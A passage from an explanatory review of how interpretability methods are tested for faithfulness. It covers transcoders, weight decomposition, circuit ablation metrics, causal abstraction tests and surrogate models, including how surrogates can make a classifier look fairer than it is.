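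Merging layers is sometimes correct, because several layers may add to the same feature without using one another's results. Cross-layer transcoders were designed for this situation. To test for it, Lange and colleagues suggest blocking what one layer passes to the next. If the layers only reinforce each other, the behavior should persist.

### Does the route matter if the predictions are right?

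In an online discussion of the Boolean example, one reader argued that faithfulness is about new inputs. An explanation with the wrong steps is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions, so the researchers should test the toy model on inputs other than −1 and +1. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no input would reveal the difference. The reader didn't dispute the definition but still cared only about wrong predictions.

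The reader's test would work on the Boolean network. If u = a − b and v = c − d are both between 1 and 2, the second layer computes ReLU(u + v − 3), so its output bends along the line u + v = 3. Outside that range, this bend disappears. A first-layer feature can only produce a bend along an entire straight line, so no finite number of such features can match the network on every real-valued input.

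For the multiplication example, the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Either account is enough to predict products, but editing one step or predicting what happens when a component fails requires the correct one. The reader's criterion could cover these uses if changes to intermediate values counted as new inputs. It would then be close to Lange's criterion but would still require testable predictions.

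### Matching slopes as well as values

One remedy is to train a transcoder to respond to small changes in the same way as the MLP. Olah adds a penalty on the difference between their Jacobians, taken here from the MLP's input to its output:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For the first three coordinates in the absolute-value example, the network's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The memorizing feature's Jacobian has ones in all nine entries. The matrices differ by 1 in six entries, so the penalty is 6, even though the outputs at p are identical.

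Computing full Jacobians for a large model would be very expensive, so Olah multiplies both by random vectors v and uses the average of

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²,

which is proportional to the full penalty. With three random signs as the entries of v, for example, the squared difference is 12 when all the signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is again 6.

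The penalty removed the memorizing feature, though some ordinary features remained slightly rotated. The penalty should also expose the skipped layer in the Boolean network if researchers compare Jacobians at the second layer. There, raising e by 0.1 on a true input raises i by 0.1 in the network but leaves i unchanged in the cross-layer transcoder.

But a transcoder could get the slopes right using features that barely fire. ReLU(100x − 99.9) has a strength of only 0.1 at x = 1 but a slope of 100, so a penalty on strength would be small. The tanh penalty helps because it is closer to counting active features. Olah also doesn't want the Jacobians to match perfectly. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain small traces of those features, which a clean explanation should leave out.

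For cross-layer transcoders, Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's decoder separately, so that the penalty for writing to four layers is about four times the penalty for writing to one. They had not tested this idea. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and let training use less compute.

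### Finding the network's own neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders and called a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both closely matched the same neuron, typically with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58% to 83% of the activations.

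They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity was only about 0.3. The neuron features, which copy the MLP's neurons, reached about the same similarity alone, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. So nearly all of the transcoder's measurable agreement with the MLP's local computation came from the neuron features.

Many of the other features in TopK transcoders stayed close to their random starting directions, and they were less likely to recur when training started from another seed. With 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 that recurred were neuron features. With a million, just under half of the recurring features were neuron features, so stable features of other kinds exist. Some of them may be useful for describing what a model represents. Transcoder features could pick out specific two-word phrases in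 about 76% of cases, while single neurons almost never could. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model uses such features.

Lange and colleagues have only preliminary evidence on cross-layer transcoders. In two public ones, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it tended to resemble a neuron, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. This is consistent with their argument, but a feature that doesn't resemble a neuron isn't necessarily false, especially if several layers compute it together.

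A direct test needs a network whose parts are already known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once, so each MLP's output is the sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons were also much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, scoring 0.866 compared with 0.605 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

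They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP output, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. For each true neuron, they found the closest learned output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had a lower normalized error (0.010 versus 0.038), even though the SAE receives as input the same output it has to reconstruct.

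One objection is that this transcoder has the same form as the MLP it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues therefore varied the number of active features and the method of selecting them, and the transcoder did best every time. Its advantage fits the finding that transcoders tend to copy neurons, but it may not carry over to ordinary models, where a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Even with the right number of features, sparsity and functional form, the transcoder did not recover all the parts. Its reconstruction was nearly perfect, with a normalized error of only 1%, but its directions were still well short of a cosine similarity of 1.

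### Splitting the weights

Transcoders learn new functions and then need evidence that these resemble the network's. Parameter decomposition starts from the network's own weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, dated April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ

Each piece uᵢvᵢᵀ reads one direction and writes another, and Δ is the original matrix minus the sum of the pieces. Each piece belongs to a single matrix, so none can write to several layers at once as a cross-layer feature does.

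A second network estimates which pieces are necessary on each input, and the outputs must stay the same whichever combination of the other pieces an adversary removes. Suppose one piece raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a simpler test might classify both as unnecessary. Here both count as necessary, because the adversary could remove just one of them and change the score.

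The same requirement discourages pieces that memorize. Suppose the network multiplies a number by 3, and an explanation uses one "times 3" piece for sentences about dogs and another for sentences about cats. Each gives the right output when used alone, but the test can leave both switched on, which gives 6 times the number. When the method had up to eight times as many pieces available, it still used about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew.

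In their main decomposition of a four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 necessary at each token. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. At a given loss, the method used fewer active parts than transcoders trained on activations, but it had the advantage of being trained on outputs. When the team trained transcoders on outputs too, the difference disappeared.

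Unlike transcoders, the method also covers attention. Most pieces in the attention layers span several attention heads, the parallel units that researchers usually study one at a time. For example, one pair of pieces helps several heads attend to the previous token.

The pieces are guaranteed to sum to the weights, but the method may still have divided them incorrectly. A stronger adversary could still find combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal changed the outputs drastically. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and about 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think an explanation has to survive every possible search, since pieces that matter only in extremely rare combinations may not be worth including. They do expect much greater robustness to be achievable. So far they have traced only a few behaviors through the pieces, such as choosing "his"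 or "her" and closing a bracket.

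## What does a circuit's faithfulness score measure?

Transcoders and weight decompositions aim to describe everything a layer does, whereas a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. To test the claim, they keep the circuit and ablate the rest, which means replacing every other component's contribution with zero, an average, or its value on another input. If the network still does the task, they call the circuit faithful. Faithfulness is a kind of behavioral fidelity, but the score depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network.

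### The indirect-object circuit

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences with two names, one of them repeated. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

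The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running and ablated the other heads by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which one. With only the circuit's heads intact, the logit difference was 3.10, which is 0.46 lower than the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance.

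Many later papers subtract a baseline:

share recovered = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is a measure of performance, and "empty" is the network with every component ablated. If the empty network had a logit difference of 0.5, the circuit's score would be 2.60 / 3.06 = 85%. The score can exceed 100% if the ablation removes components that lowered performance.

Logit difference is also a narrow measure of behavior, because it compares only two tokens. If ablating the rest of the network lowered both names' logits by 10, the circuit would still score 87%, even though the ablated network would almost never output either name.

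### Completeness and minimality

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, made up for most of the loss. A circuit can therefore recover the output without containing everything the network can use to produce it.

Suppose a network has two identical copies of a circuit, and either copy is enough for a logit difference of 4. The first copy alone scores 100%. To expose the omission, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of components K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compare the logit differences F that remain:

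incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the first copy, removing it leaves the circuit empty, with a logit difference of 0, while the model still has the second copy and a logit difference of 4. A complete circuit should have low incompleteness for every K.

Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing unnecessary. A component belongs if removing it affects performance once some other set of components is gone. In the example, damaging one copy has no effect while the other works, but it ruins performance after the other is removed, so both copies belong in the circuit.

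All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to satisfy. The circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search that built K one head at a time found sets with incompleteness as high as 3.09, most of the original logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup name movers or the "negative" name movers, which lower the correct name's score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's, but removing components at random easily showed that it was less complete. Someone choosing between the two circuits by output recovery alone would therefore have picked the one that omitted more of the known parts.

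Wang and colleagues also had some evidence from outside the ablation tests. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right name should lead it to make more errors. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the wrong name, "John". They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing about the circuit.

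Newer papers often use a version of completeness that takes less compute. They ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and check whether performance falls to that of the empty network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets the ideal at 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Korznikov and colleagues applied both measures to 16 prompts in their language model with sparse MLPs. A median of 12 neurons was enough to recover 95% of the right word's probability. But even when circuits had 20 neurons, ablating them left more than a fifth of that probability in 5 of the 16 cases, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word.

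Published circuits can also include unnecessary connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the connections in two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that researchers make when ablating a network. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network (into layers, heads or neurons), whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to substitute, and at which token positions. They also choose whether to destroy the signal on a normal input or restore it on an altered one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. The performance metric is a seventh choice. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies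 and found that no two made all the same choices.

They then retested the indirect-object circuit with various changes to the original method.

| What they varied | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Components (nodes) or connections (edges) | Much higher when ablating edges |
| Average or resampled values | Lower with values from another prompt, though clearly so only for nodes |
| Token positions | Lower when ablating at every position instead of those the circuit specifies |
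| Number of sentences behind the average | Higher with more sentences |
| Order of the names | Higher when the first name in the sentence is the one repeated |
| Order of averaging | Higher when averaging each prompt's percentage |

The original test gave a faithfulness score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. They found this concerning because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this version of the test best matches the original claim.

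The order of averaging matters because the model barely prefers the right name on some prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Comparing the averages gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. In real data, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if its logit difference is too large on some prompts and too small on others.

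For a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays, changing only the substituted values lowered the accuracy from above chance to zero. With three sports to choose from, guessing would score 33%, and replacing every component in the network with its average scored about the same. Values from another prompt always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model toward a wrong answer, and both the circuit and the network with every component replaced scored 0%. The original work was meant only to locate where the recall happens, so this result doesn't refute it.

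A tiny transformer compiled from a known program let Miller and colleagues see why the choice of ablation matters. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its signal with the signal from another input changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information and makes the connection look essential. Three automated methods had seemed to miss part of the "true" circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly when it was defined with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

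Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation. A researcher should ablate with zeros to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and with averages to take that behavior for granted and study how the model selects the name. On this view, the scores differ because each ablation tests the circuit on a somewhat different task, not because they are noisy measurements of the same quantity.

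### Fixed tests, and circuits in the wrong order

A benchmark can deal with this sensitivity by fixing the choices in advance. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) pairs every test input with a specified alternative input and replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the alternative. It uses the formula that subtracts the baseline, and scores circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network, so that nobody has to choose a cutoff.

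They also split faithfulness into two measures because researchers had been using the word for two different goals. Both measures use a plot of the share of the model's performance recovered against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit that omits the negative name movers might recover 120% of the logit difference, and the extra 20% would improve its ratio but worsen its distance. The distance is therefore closer to behavioral fidelity, while the ratio is more useful for finding what makes a model good at a task.

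A 2025 competition used both measures (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes the distance measure because a method that correctly finds strong negative components will include them in its small circuits, which lowers those circuits' scores.

Apart from the question of what a score of 87% means, a higher score may not indicate a better circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They judged the better circuit by how well it reproduced the model's answers on new prompts, always replacing activations outside the circuit with those from another prompt. (For a task about years, they counted any valid answer as correct.) They then checked whether that circuit also had the better score on the usual faithfulness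 measure, here based on KL divergence.

For circuits found by four automated methods in pretrained models, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when both tests used the same kind of ablation. These errors matter less than their frequency suggests, because the higher-scoring circuit was worse by an average of only about one to two percentage points, on test sets of 100 prompts, and KL divergence and agreement rates can rank stand-ins differently anyway. Changing the ablation caused much larger errors. For circuits made by editing the published one for the year task, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when zeros replaced the resampled activations in the score. In those misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

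Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the changed activations outside the circuits, which give the circuits' components inputs they wouldn't receive in the intact model. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original activations outside them. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher score, and the result held on new prompts. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the strength of this evidence depends on how easily the same search would reverse a *correct* ranking.

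A published circuit may explain little of the behavior under a stricter test. In the same study, the indirect-object circuit matched the model's answers on 99% of new prompts, but a well-known circuit for completing Python documentation matched them on only 34%.

Researchers have responded by reporting more numbers. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways and reports results for several ablation methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beats all of its random sets. Beating random sets is a weak test, but a useful one given how close partly random dictionaries came to trained SAEs. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed a framework with five dimensions of evaluation, so the field has yet to settle on a standard.

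### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests which parts of a circuit matter, but not what they do. Two researchers could choose the same 26 heads and get the same score while disagreeing completely about what those heads do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method that also tests claims about each part's role.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. A researcher thinks that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D combines the two results with OR. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another part, C, don't matter. If the hypothesis is right, A should be in an equivalent state for (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. We can then run the network on the first input but give A its activation from the second, and give C its activation from any input. Causal scrubbing makes every kind of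 swap that the hypothesis permits, working back from the output along every path, and compares the average loss with the original loss.

A clear rise in loss counts against the hypothesis, because it means that some swap the hypothesis treats as harmless affected the network's output. A false hypothesis can still pass, as Redwood Research acknowledges, because the test only checks whether the network treats certain inputs alike. If every first number above 3 in the dataset were odd and all the others were even, then "exceeds 3" and "is odd" would allow the same swaps. The same kind of confound gave the one-pixel classifiers high RSA scores.

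A vague hypothesis can also pass, because it permits few swaps. For example, the claim that the output depends somehow on the entire input permits almost none. Redwood Research regards this as useful, since researchers can start with a broad claim and make it more specific while watching the loss. The test still compares outputs, even though all the swaps happen inside the network. It also uses an average loss, which can hide errors that cancel.

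Redwood Research uses activations from other inputs because calling a part unimportant usually means that it carries no relevant information, not that the network could run without it. Averages can give later layers values they have never received, such as a mean of 0 for a component whose activation is always 1 or −1. But Geng and colleagues found that activations from real prompts can also disrupt a circuit when they appear in the wrong context. Causal scrubbing is also limited in practice because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

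### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes changes that should have no effect, while an interchange intervention makes a change that should have a particular effect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory, in which an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network if matching changes to both have matching results.

One standard test case is the task (a = b) = (c = d), which is true if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first works out whether a = b and stores the answer in certain neurons. For the input (1, 1, 2, 2), both pairs match, so the output is "true". For (1, 3, 2, 2), the first pair doesn't match. The test runs the network on the first input but sets those neurons to their values from the second. The algorithm with the same change computes "false = true", which is false, so the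 network should also output "false". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Changing the memory of a sorting algorithm between passes was an informal version of this test.

A variable may be spread across many neurons. To find such a variable, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces *distributed alignment search*, which learns a rotation of the activations and looks for the variable in the rotated coordinates. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, this method was the best at locating variables, while SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons.

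Low accuracy shows that the network doesn't run the proposed algorithm at the proposed location, but it might run the same algorithm elsewhere. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers have to choose which alignments to test, and may miss the real structure if they choose the wrong ones.

The opposite error is also possible, because a swap can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation is (a, b), where a encodes the variable, b is always 0, and later layers use only b. If the search picks the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707), replacing the component of (1, 0) along that direction with the one from (−1, 0) gives (0, −1). The output then changes in response to the variable, even though a never affects the output when the network runs normally.

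Makelov and colleagues raised this concern about subspace swaps in 2023, and Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model. That defense is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which steps the model takes on its own. The accuracy score can't show whether an explanation matches those steps, because it is also computed from the outputs.

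### How many explanations pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation passes these tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs.

They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron that fitted its activations and those of the neurons feeding it. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

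They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The two algorithms perform different computations. The first one's intermediate values distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1) but not (0, 1) from (1, 0), and the second one's do the reverse. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's neurons with perfect accuracy.

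So the problem also affects checks that use activations, since thousands of gate assignments fit the network's activations. Linear networks showed that many sets of activations can produce the same outputs. Here, one network's activations are consistent with many accounts of how it computes them.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

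One reply is that these networks have far more capacity than a single logic gate needs. Training a network on several gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that fewer explanations fit a network that performs many tasks. But a language model is also much larger, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

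Describing circuits in less detail might also help. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) contrasts the evidence that circuits are not unique with a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, who found that the coarser structure of circuits stays consistent across training and model size. Researchers may be able to agree that a model detects repeated names before copying the remaining one, even if they can't agree on the exact connections.

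Another reply, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, is that uniqueness may not matter. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. It may be enough for an explanation to predict what a model does and allow people to control it. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't produce a single answer for those who want one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter forms of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all the network's states, including those outside the circuit.

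### Maps that fit any algorithm

An algorithm can pass interchange tests largely because of the mapping between it and the network. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and reflections, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, essentially any algorithm for a task passes the interchange tests on any network that solves the task.

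The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. It also assumes that the network has enough suitably ordered neurons to hold the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, an activation is enough to identify the input. An unrestricted map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do from the activation, then produce a new activation that makes the remaining layers output the required answer.

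Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. On the indirect-object task, they reached 100% interchange accuracy with language models whose weights were random. These models had learned nothing, so they can't have been running the algorithm.

Some interchange tests are still useful despite this result. The proof only shows that a suitable map exists, and learning one that works on new cases is harder. The flexible map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. An explanation of how a model handles names ought to work for new names, so testing on them would have shown that this map was inadequate.

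Restricting the map also helps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training, while a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. This suggests the linear map was detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree but can't justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may have learned part of the task too. They recommend linear maps when researchers have independent reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

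## Does a simpler model trained to copy a network's outputs explain it?

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that learns to give the same outputs as the network. People then read the surrogate as an explanation of the network. Unlike the explanations so far, it uses nothing from inside the network, such as activations, weights or components. A transcoder is also a trained imitation, but it has to match particular layers, whereas a surrogate only has to match the final output.

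### From decision trees to local lines

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained networks. A decision tree is a series of simple questions about an input, such as whether an applicant earns more than $40,000, and each path of answers ends in a prediction. They trained the trees on the network's predictions instead of the correct answers. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists their paper among the early examples of comparing a simpler model's outputs with the network's, which is still a common test.

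Write f for the network, g for the surrogate and μ for a distribution of inputs. Researchers choose g from a class of simple models to minimize

D = E[(g(x) − f(x))²], averaged over inputs x drawn from μ.

For yes-or-no decisions, they usually report the share of inputs on which g(x) = f(x).

A global surrogate, like Craven and Shavlik's trees, has to match the network across a whole dataset, while a local surrogate only has to match it near one input. LIME, a popular local method from 2016, generates variations on the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs. If the network computes x², for example, a good linear fit near x = 3 is 6x − 9. At 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the network 9.61, but at 0 the line gives −9 and the network 0.

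The main advantage of surrogates is that an outsider can build one just by querying a company's model, without access to its internals. The same method works on models that aren't neural networks. The outsider can also use the surrogate to answer practical questions, such as whether a higher income would change a loan decision. They could query the network directly about one applicant at a time, but a short decision tree covers many applicants at once.

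A surrogate's answers about an input are only as reliable as its match to the network near that input. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, built local surrogates around 50 inputs that were almost exactly on a small classifier's decision boundary. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighborhood but 0.109 close to the input, because most of the sampled variations were further away. The classifier is probably harder than average to imitate on such inputs, but people are also likely to want explanations for them.

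Burger also tested two standard ways of generating variations on census records. About 73% of the generated records broke physical constraints, for example by giving someone a negative capital gain. In another experiment, changing the sampling method changed the surrogates' coefficients without a comparable change in how well the surrogates matched the classifier. People read the coefficients as the explanation, so they couldn't use the fidelity score to decide which explanation to believe.

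### What a close copy can lose

In *Faithful to What?* (2025, revised February 2026), Eshbaugh asked whether a linear surrogate keeps what makes a network better than simpler models. The paper's linearity score is the share of variance in the network's outputs, rather than its activations, that the best linear imitation explains.

As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of x sin x between −4 and 4. This curve has the same height at x and −x, so the best-fitting straight line is flat. The network explained 98% of the variance in the data, and its linearity score was −0.01.

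On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92, meaning it reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network explained 87% of the variance in actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%. The surrogate explained only 67%, so it lost the network's whole advantage over the linear model. This is possible because that advantage was only nine percentage points and the surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's predictions.

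Some of this loss was unavoidable, because a linear surrogate could at most have matched the baseline, which is the best linear model for the data. Oddly, the surrogate fell 11 points short. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored all three models on the same data, a linear trend would have to account for 11 of the 13 points of variance that the network left unexplained. A trained network would be unlikely to leave such a simple trend uncorrected, so the shortfall may partly reflect how Eshbaugh split the data or fitted the surrogate.

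Eshbaugh trained the models to predict California house prices using data from the middle 80% of incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest 10%, but fell to 0.289 in the poorest 10%. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range, but 0.086 lower among the richest, because the network's predictions were much worse there.

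Fidelity can still measure how well a surrogate describes the network, including the network's mistakes, but high fidelity isn't evidence that the surrogate shows why the network predicts well.

### Matches that fail on new inputs

A copy can also match the network on familiar inputs and diverge on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified the vectors that a trained model's attention layer compares to compute its attention weights, rather than training a separate surrogate. One of their checks was whether the final prediction stayed the same.

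One task was to close nested brackets of 20 types, with up to ten levels of nesting in training. On bracket patterns from training, the researchers could reduce the model's vectors to four dimensions and still get the same prediction nearly every time. On new patterns, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. Even with eight dimensions, it failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The simplified vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the original needed for new cases.

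A different simplification was misleading in the opposite direction. When Friedman and colleagues forced the model to attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, its predictions matched the original's on every test except deeper nesting. The simplified model did slightly better there, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original.

Models trained to complete Java code showed similar gaps. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the next characters repeated a name from earlier in the function. For those characters, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on another language. But more deeply nested Java code produced no visible gap, so a test on new inputs can also miss the problem.

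These were small models, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. A later study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed the likely cause in a simpler network. The network identified an easy feature perfectly using only the two highest-variance directions of its activations, but it performed at chance on a hard feature with fewer than four. The two-direction version would have scored perfectly on a test set that depended only on the easy feature.

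Small errors can also accumulate when a surrogate takes a series of actions. Bewley describes decision trees that imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees scored above 99.9% on unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Each action changes what the driver faces next, so one rare disagreement can put the surrogate in a situation that the original would never have reached. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to measure fidelity in the situations the original encounters or in those the surrogate encounters, since the two scores can differ.

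### Surrogates that make a classifier look fair

Average agreement also doesn't show who the errors affect. Suppose a network approves 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another. A surrogate that disagrees with it on ten applicants in each group could approve 50 in both. The surrogate would match 90% of the network's decisions but have none of its 20-point gap in approval rates.

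Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that the change in the gap equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, counting wrongly added approvals as positive and wrongly removed ones as negative. Here the averages are −0.10 and 0.10, which differ by the missing 0.20. Agreement is 90% in both groups, so an auditor has to check the direction of the errors as well as the agreement rates to find the problem.

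Such comparisons are still useful when the groups' agreement rates differ. On four real datasets, Balagopalan and colleagues studied surrogates that nobody had designed to mislead. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for some disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21% below the average.

Someone could also choose a flattering surrogate on purpose, a practice known as fairwashing. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that surrogates could look much fairer than the classifiers they described and still agree with them on most decisions. The agreement also held for people whose records weren't used to build the surrogate, so a test on new people from the same population would not have exposed the fairwashing. They suggest measuring how widely fairness varies among all surrogates with similarly high fidelity. If the range is wide,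 one surrogate's apparent fairness is weak evidence that the classifier is fair. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that fairwashing can't be ruled out completely, because any imperfect surrogate will differ from the classifier somewhere.

*How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead by leaving out a feature that the classifier uses, if other features can stand in for it. For example, if a classifier uses applicants' race, and postal code exactly predicts race among the people tested, a surrogate that uses only postal codes could match every decision. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need applicants whose race differs from what their postal code predicts, and a random sample may contain none.

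DFKI, a German AI research center, recommends also measuring "internal fidelity", or how closely the two models' reasons for their predictions match. One way is to list the features that most influence each model's prediction on the same input and check how much the lists overlap. This could catch the postal-code surrogate. But the lists are themselves explanations of the models and may be wrong.

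### Distilling one network into another

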